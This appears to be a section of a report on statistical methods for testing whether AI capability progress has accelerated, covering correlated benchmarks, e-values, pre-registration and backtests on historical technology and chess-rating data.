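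Real benchmark scores are correlated about this strongly. Zhu cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component accounted for 90% of the variation across five benchmarks, though with only 19 models.

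These correlations are too high to use directly in the formula, because part of each comes from the shared upward trend. A test for acceleration should use the correlation between departures from that trend. If release dates explain half the variance in the common factor, as in Zhu's data, removing the time trend lowers a correlation of 0.73 to about 0.57, and ten indicators are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. The adjustment barely changes the answer, because a model that is unusually good for its release date tends to be good at most things.

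*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a code-writing benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge, although some of its correlations rest on as few as five models. Correlations also depend on which models are included. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that 40% of benchmark pairs had significant negative correlations in a conditional analysis. It attributes this to Simpson's paradox, where a relationship across a whole population reverses within groups. A correlation estimated from hundreds of models of all sizes may therefore be wrong for the dozen at the frontier.

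### E-values

Analysts who cannot estimate the dependence between indicators can use e-values, a measure of evidence that is easier to combine. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, describe an e-value as the result of a bet against the hypothesis of no change. The bettor stakes 1 unit for a payout that cannot be negative and must average at most 1 if nothing has changed. The probability of a payout of 20 or more is therefore at most 1/20 if nothing has changed, so such a payout is at least as strong evidence as a p-value of 0.05. Likelihood ratios between two fully specified hypotheses are e-values.

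The average of several e-values is an e-value even if they depend on each other, because averaging bets cannot raise the expected payout above 1. Vovk and Wang prove that no other rule that treats all the e-values alike does better, except when the combined e-value provides no evidence. Multiplying e-values gives much stronger results, but each bet must have an average payout of at most 1 given the results of all the earlier ones. Independent e-values meet this condition.

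A formula such as e = 1/(2√p) converts p-values to e-values. For the ten invented p-values, the e-values range from 11.2 down to 0.55, with a product of about 1,900 and an average of 3.2. The average is always a valid combined e-value, and the product is also valid if the indicators are independent. To judge a single indicator, Vovk and Wang take the lowest average among all the groups that include it, which cuts A's e-value from 11.2 to 2.7.

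However, converting p-values to e-values loses evidence. An average e-value of 3.2 gives a p-value of only 0.31, while Bonferroni gives 10 × 0.002, or 0.02, from the same data and is also valid under any dependence. E-values are more useful when an analyst builds them directly from new observations and tracks them over time.

Suppose each new model has a 50% chance of landing above a known trend line if progress is steady, and an 80% chance after an acceleration. The likelihood ratio, which serves as the e-value here, is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a model above the line and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for one below. An analyst with three indicators can average their e-values for each release, then multiply the averages across releases.

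| Release | Coding | Mathematics | Science | Average | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.9 |

If progress is steady, the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the analyst checks it. The same is true of a Bayes factor for a fully specified change. The product is 5.9 after five releases, and three more releases with every indicator above the line would take it past 20. Multiplying all 15 e-values would give 72, but that treats three scores from one model as independent evidence.

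The guarantee fails for a series of record-setting models because such a series is biased upward. The analyst should therefore choose the models in advance, for example by using the main numbered releases of named companies.

### Three metrics out of four

Epoch AI's study of four metrics is the most prominent attempt to combine indicators of AI progress. The ECI, time horizons and a mathematics index all sped up, but WeirdML V2 did not. Agreement among metrics is weaker evidence of acceleration when their errors are correlated. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each metric, the chance of three or more false alarms would be about 1 in 2,000 if the metrics were independent, and about 1 in 45 if their pairwise correlations were 0.7. These figures illustrate the effect of correlation and are not the false-alarm rates of Epoch AI's method, which compared forecast errors rather than p-values.

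The metrics cover many of the same models, and the three metrics that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, describes the mathematics index as a subset of the ECI's benchmarks. *METR Time Horizons* nevertheless uses the ECI to check METR's result, because time horizons cover only coding while the ECI is broader. Epoch AI also calls the accelerations on the two measures consistent. Agreement between them is evidence against errors specific to METR's tasks, such as a few wrong human completion times, but not against errors that affect both measures.

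Lewis suspects such an error, because newer tests separate models more sharply and could make steady progress look faster. The other two metrics are loosely consistent with this. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a low slope, has no join between old and new tests, and its trend has no bend. The mathematics index does have a join, since its one test from before 2024 has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the others, and Lewis thinks its bend is smaller than the ECI's. But Lewis also suggests that the old benchmarks' slopes could look low simply because most testing involves recent models, which score near the top of those benchmarks.

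WeirdML cannot settle the question, because its early record is so short that a break could have gone undetected. Comparing companies is a better test. If the ECI scale stretches above a certain level, every developer's trend should steepen when its models reach that level. The frontier passed 130 in May 2024, and Anthropic reached it a month later with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best score rose by about 11 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 14 a year from then to Claude Opus 4.5. That acceleration is much smaller than the near-doubling at the frontier, which is evidence against a simple stretch in the scale, though weak evidence because Claude 2's 90% interval is 19 points wide. The comparison also doesn't rule out Lewis's other possibility, that new benchmarks favoured skills at which the first reasoning models were especially strong.

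On balance, the agreement between metrics adds some evidence, but closer to what one extra indicator would add than three. The later scores that stayed on the faster ECI trend are better evidence, because Epoch AI had already published that trend.

### What an independent indicator would be

Independent indicators would use different tasks, scales and evaluators, so that an error in one would not help an analyst predict errors in the others. Full independence is impossible because every indicator measures the same few frontier models, so a single exceptional model can raise the scores on all of them.

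Estimates derived from an existing index, such as time horizons inferred from ECI scores, add no evidence about acceleration beyond the index itself. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these inferred horizons with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The companies' own measurements could add evidence about acceleration, but their lower level does not show whether progress has sped up. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, though four months is too short to establish a trend.

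Tasks that computers cannot check automatically would also help. Newsroom America's example is choosing a new research direction. Financial data are further removed from benchmarks. Lewis notes that AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, which is steady growth on a logarithmic scale, but that any effect on employment is still hard to see.

Forecasts can share evidence in the same way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use several methods to predict when AI will outperform the best human AI researchers. Most give dates in 2027, but at least two rely on METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, and others use Anthropic's internal data. If METR's estimate is too high, several forecasts will be wrong together.

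### Analyst choices as hidden tests

A single reported p-value can also conceal many tests. An analyst looking for acceleration has to choose a start date, a rule for which models count as the frontier, a scale and a breakpoint. Three start dates, two frontier rules, two scales and three breakpoints give 36 possible analyses. These share most of their data, so their results are highly correlated. But even if every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 15%, compared with 5% for a single test. Running only one analysis, but choosing it after looking at a chart, has much the same effect.

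The next table shows how much two of these choices can affect the slopes fitted to the 17 record-setters from the break tests. Each cell gives the slopes of two joined lines, in ECI points a year, and their ratio.

| First model included | Break on 8 April 2024 | Break on 12 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) | 8.3, then 15.5 (ratio 1.9) | 9.1, then 16.8 (ratio 1.8) |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 4.5, then 16.0 (ratio 3.6) | 6.3, then 18.0 (ratio 2.8) |
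| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.7, then 16.2 (ratio 6.1) | 7.4, then 17.6 (ratio 2.4) |

All six versions show an acceleration, and the later slope stays between 15.5 and 18. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one varies by a factor of more than three, almost entirely because the earlier slope varies. Depending on the version used, an analyst could correctly calculate that the pace of progress had doubled or that it had increased sixfold.

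Which models are included can matter as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could support a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change in slope. Adding unreleased models makes that interpretation much harder to defend, and the latest additions raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. The choice of baseline can also affect the result. According to Bot Mutiny, METR compares Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and lists an unusually slow baseline as one reason its estimate could be too high.

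Choices made before the trend analysis can also change the apparent trend. In a review of its modelling assumptions, METR found that removing publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. The drop for Opus 4.6, the newest point, is nearly three-quarters of a doubling, or about three months of progress. Capping task lengths at eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15% and affected older models less. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR examined reduce recent 50% horizons, so they would also make any recent acceleration look smaller.

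### Fixing the rule or publishing every version

Pre-registration removes these hidden tests by fixing the choices before the data exist. For example, an analyst could publish a rule now and apply it on 1 December 2027. The analyst would name three companies in advance, take their main numbered releases from the year before that date, and score the whole series on the version of the ECI then in use. They would report an acceleration only if the new slope exceeded 14 points a year by two standard errors. With six evenly spaced releases, scatter of 2 points and a known old trend, this rule would give a false alarm about 2% of the time and detect a rise to 21 points a year about two-thirds of the time.

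The rule also has to state what happens if a company stops numbering its models or Epoch AI retires the index. It can only test future data, since everyone has already seen the 2024 break. Epoch AI fixed part of its analysis in advance by choosing a six-month main forecast period. Its study produced 30 rankings of the eight curves for each metric, across all the data preparations, error measures and forecast periods, and this choice reduced them to six.

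For past data, the alternative is to publish the result of every reasonable combination of choices, as in the table of slope ratios, so that readers can see which conclusions hold across them. The share of these analyses that show an acceleration is not a probability, because the analyses overlap and the analyst decides which ones are reasonable. To get a valid p-value, the analyst can simulate many records with steady progress, run every analysis on each, and count how often the full set of results is at least as strong as the set from the real data.

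METR's assessment of Anthropic comes close to such a table, because it gives the range of slope ratios under alternative analysis choices. The lowest ratio in that range is 1.1, well below the main estimate's 95% lower bound of 1.5. The 95% interval allows only for sampling error within one analysis.

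## Checking the methods on historical technology data

Analysts cannot pre-register a test for a change they have already seen, but they can backtest their methods. In a backtest, the analyst picks a past date, uses only the information available then to make a forecast or run a test, and scores the result against what happened next. Repeating this with later dates gives many trials from one record. Epoch AI compared eight curves this way, and Anthropic did the same when it refitted its index at past release dates.

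Forecasts are easy to score by comparing them with later data, but to score a detection rule, the analyst must first know when the trend really changed. Without that knowledge, the analyst cannot count false alarms and missed changes or measure delays in detection.

Later information can leak into a backtest and make a method look better than it was. One source is revised data. The ECI dates from 2025, and each refit can change old scores, so a test that starts in 2023 uses better measurements than anyone had then. Another is selection, because researchers tend to collect data on technologies that succeeded. A third is tuning. An analyst who tries several thresholds and keeps the one that detects a known break learns little about how well it will detect the next one.

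### How well cost trends continue

Most backtests of technology trends test extrapolation rather than break detection. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six proposed laws for the cost of a technology. The two best known are

Moore's law: cost = Be^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = Bx^(−w)

where t is time, x is the total number of units produced so far, and the other letters are constants. Under Moore's law, costs fall by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, they fall by the same percentage each time total production doubles.

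The data covered 62 technologies, including beer and transistors, with 10 to 39 years of annual figures each. The researchers treated each possible year as the present, fitted the laws to the earlier data and forecast every later year. Five of the laws produced 37,745 forecast errors in total. The formula fitted to these errors implies that forecasts typically miss by about 10% one year ahead, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of 3 after twenty.

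Wright's law did best, narrowly ahead of Moore's law. Production of most technologies grew roughly exponentially, and in that case the two laws make the same prediction. The sixth law, proposed by Nordhaus, combined time and production. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also found little difference between the two laws, using yearly changes for 51 products and technologies. They tested Wright's law using the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. A backtest of a link between AI capability and training compute has the same unfair advantage if it uses the compute that companies later bought.

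### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so shocks accumulate. If the shocks are independent, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, and it dominates once the forecast looks further ahead than the record looks back. With five past changes, the typical error ten years ahead is 5.5K. With sixteen, it is 4.0K.

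They made 8,212 forecasts for 53 technologies, each from only six years of data. Because these forecasts overlap, they also simulated many artificial data sets of the same size and ran the same forecasts on them, to see how large the errors should be. The real squared errors were about twice what independent shocks would produce. To match them, the model needed a link between neighbouring shocks:

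yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁, with θ = 0.63

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the drift and v is a random shock, 63% of which carries over into the next year's change. An alarm rule that ignored this carryover would raise too many false alarms. If the true variance is twice the assumed variance, a one-sided test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 12%.

Technologies that improved faster were also noisier, with yearly shocks equal to roughly three-quarters of yearly progress. Under the delay formula for accumulating shocks, with an average run length of 100 observations, that ratio implies that detecting a doubled pace takes about five years, whether the technology improves quickly or slowly. The ECI has been much steadier, with yearly shocks about a sixth of its yearly progress, though that estimate comes from only seven quarterly readings.

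Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks. They saw clear examples in their data but judged breaks too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts. Forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested. This supports their judgment, because older data would have made the forecasts worse if the pace had often shifted.

The way the researchers selected technologies weakens the evidence somewhat. They started with 66 and removed 13 that had not improved significantly over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster who had only the early part of each record could not have known which technologies to remove.

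### How often technology trends break

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for breaks directly. It measured a jump by how many years early the new level arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers recorded every jump of at least 10 years and classed jumps of at least 100 years as large. They also judged by eye whether each jump was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

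| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons, caused the 14 large and robust jumps. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were jumps of this kind. At that rate, six record-setting AI models a year would produce one such jump about every twelve years.

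But that figure is a poor prior for AI. The researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats its rates as loose upper bounds. The survey's jumps are also far larger than any in the AI record. When reasoning models appeared, the ECI jumped by about nine months of progress at the old pace, well short of the survey's ten-year minimum. Changes that small could be much more common than jumps of ten years or more.

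The number of discontinuities also depends on the curve that the researchers extrapolate. Two measures of British warship size contain eleven and six discontinuities relative to linear or exponential trends, but none relative to a hyperbolic trend. The hyperbolic curve that the ships followed approaches infinity in the late 1860s, at about the time the data end.

For studying acceleration, it is more useful to know whether progress sped up after the jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. These 14 were among the 20 trends that had a discontinuity.

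Superconductors show a clear change in the rate of progress. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new family of materials appeared in 1986 and 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year after that. The steamship *Great Eastern* was instead a one-time jump in size. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and on many measures nobody built a larger one for some forty years.

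By this count, a jump in an AI index makes a lasting change of pace more likely. Grace describes the count as a quick observation that needs checking and does not report how long each faster period lasted.

### Backtests of detection itself

Detection rules have been tested much less on real data. Van den Burg and Williams (2020) report in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* that researchers usually evaluate them on simulated data, or on a few familiar series where the recorded dates of change are unreliable. They tested 14 algorithms on 37 real series and asked five people to mark the changes in each. Human labels avoid the need for simulated data, but people who can see the whole series mark changes with hindsight, so an algorithm can match their labels without detecting changes soon after they happen.

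For AI, the nearest equivalent is a single run by Ho and colleagues, who applied the slope-ratio rule from their simulations to the real record up to late 2025. It placed a break in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 capability units a year before and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 was below their threshold of 2, so the rule gave no alarm.

Later models stayed on the faster trend, so the method seems to have narrowly missed a real acceleration. A threshold of 1.9 would have detected it, but choosing that number now would be tuning the method to a known outcome. The run also used the whole record at once, so it cannot show how soon the method would have raised an alarm.

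### A worked backtest on chess ratings

Computer chess has a longer record than language models. From 1984 to 2023 the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by playing them against each other. The rating of the best program rose from 1,631 to 3,586.

The rule in this backtest is a CUSUM on yearly gains. At the end of each year it takes the average and standard deviation of the previous ten gains, and expresses the new gain as a surprise z, in standard deviations above that average. The score is

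Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + z − ½)

which suits a rise of one standard deviation in the yearly gain. That was about 40 points, or nearly a doubling of the pace. The alarm threshold is ln 20, or 3.0. The list has no figure for 1994, so the example splits the gain from 1993 to 1995 evenly and starts monitoring in 1996.

| Year | Gain | Average of previous ten | Surprise (z) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 31 | 48 | −0.4 | 0 |
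| 1997 | 81 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1998 | 42 | 50 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1999 | 134 | 47 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 13 | 57 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2001 | 102 | 47 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2002 | 50 | 58 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2003 | 32 | 59 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2004 | 9 | 56 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2005 | 8 | 53 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 2006 | 94 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2007 | 33 | 57 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2008 | 303 | 52 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The alarm comes at the end of 2008, the year the program Deep Rybka 3 took the lead, with no false alarms before it. A threshold of 2 would have given one false alarm, in 1999. Twelve years without a false alarm is only weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because a rule that gave one every 20 years on average would still have a 55% chance of giving none in twelve.

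It is doubtful whether the 2008 alarm was correct. The top rating rose by only 3 points over the next five years, so the pace had not increased. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* calls 2008 a four-year discontinuity and attributes part of it to faster test computers, which arrived at the same time as the new program. The average program on the list gained about 120 points at that time. Without those 120 points, the score for 2008 would have been 2.5, too low to trigger the alarm.

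The real record contains no clear, lasting acceleration, so measuring the delay requires adding one. Adding 50 points to every yearly gain from a chosen year onwards roughly doubles the pace. The table shows when the rule would have detected the change.

| Faster pace begins (January) | Alarm (end of year) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1999 | 4 years |
| 1997 | 1999 | 3 years |
| 1998 | 1999 | 2 years |
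| 1999 | 1999 | 1 year |
| 2000 | 2001 | 2 years |
| 2001 | 2002 | 2 years |
| 2002 | 2008 | 7 years |

Much of the delay depends on chance. The first four accelerations all set off the alarm in 1999, when the real gain happened to be large. The last one began just before several years of small real gains. By the time the real gains recovered, the ten-year average already reflected much of the faster pace, and the alarm did not go off until the jump in 2008.

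A fixed baseline has the opposite fault. A straight line fitted to 1984–1993 predicts a rating of 3,177 for 2008, which is high because the line doesn't account for the slower progress of the intervening years. Deep Rybka 3 was only 61 points above that line, not much more than the line's typical residual of 46, so the largest jump in the record would have looked ordinary.

The moving baseline also works poorly after a jump. The gain of 303 points stays in it for ten years and at first raises the standard deviation from 44 to 90, so the rule can hardly detect a second change. The analyst could restart the baseline after an alarm, but would then have to wait years for enough new data. This example also involves hindsight, because anyone who sets up such a rule today knows about 2008.

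### Two AI forecasts that fell behind

Ho and colleagues also backtested a forecast by extending the trend in record scores forward from the start of September 2024. The forecast slightly underestimated record scores over the following year. They chose the date as a worst case, because the first reasoning models came out that month and every later record-setter in their data was a reasoning model. A single worst-case test can show how a forecast fails, but it can't be used to estimate how often forecasts fail.

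The miss looks larger on the published ECI. A line through the nine record-setters released before September 2024 rises by 8.3 points a year and predicts 140 for August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 that month, about 14 months ahead of the line. But the nine models are so scattered around the line that the 95% prediction interval extends 13 points on either side of the predicted score. A rule that triggered an alarm only for a record outside the interval would have given none in the first year. The CUSUM in the earlier example gave an alarm in March 2025, but it treated the old trend as exactly known.

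Cotra's forecast of time horizons failed faster. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published on Planned Obsolescence within about two months of the forecast, she raised her estimate to over 100 hours.

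Steady growth to Cotra's median forecast would have put the horizon at 6.7 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and steady growth to her 80th percentile would have put it at 7.3 hours. A rule that raised an alarm above the 80th-percentile path would have been triggered by the first new model. It would also have been prone to false alarms, because Cotra gave a 20% chance that the horizon would end the year above that path, and measurement error adds to the risk.

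A stricter rule would not have flagged anything. METR's 95% interval for the model includes both paths, and the result is much less surprising if all models share one steepness.

Cotra had other reasons to revise. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated to take more than eight hours. AI agents had also completed some very well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. An alarm rule based only on the headline horizon would not have taken this evidence into account.

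Cotra was right to revise her estimate upward, but may have raised it too far. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is at the top of her original range and less than half of her new estimate, though it was measured on newer tasks.
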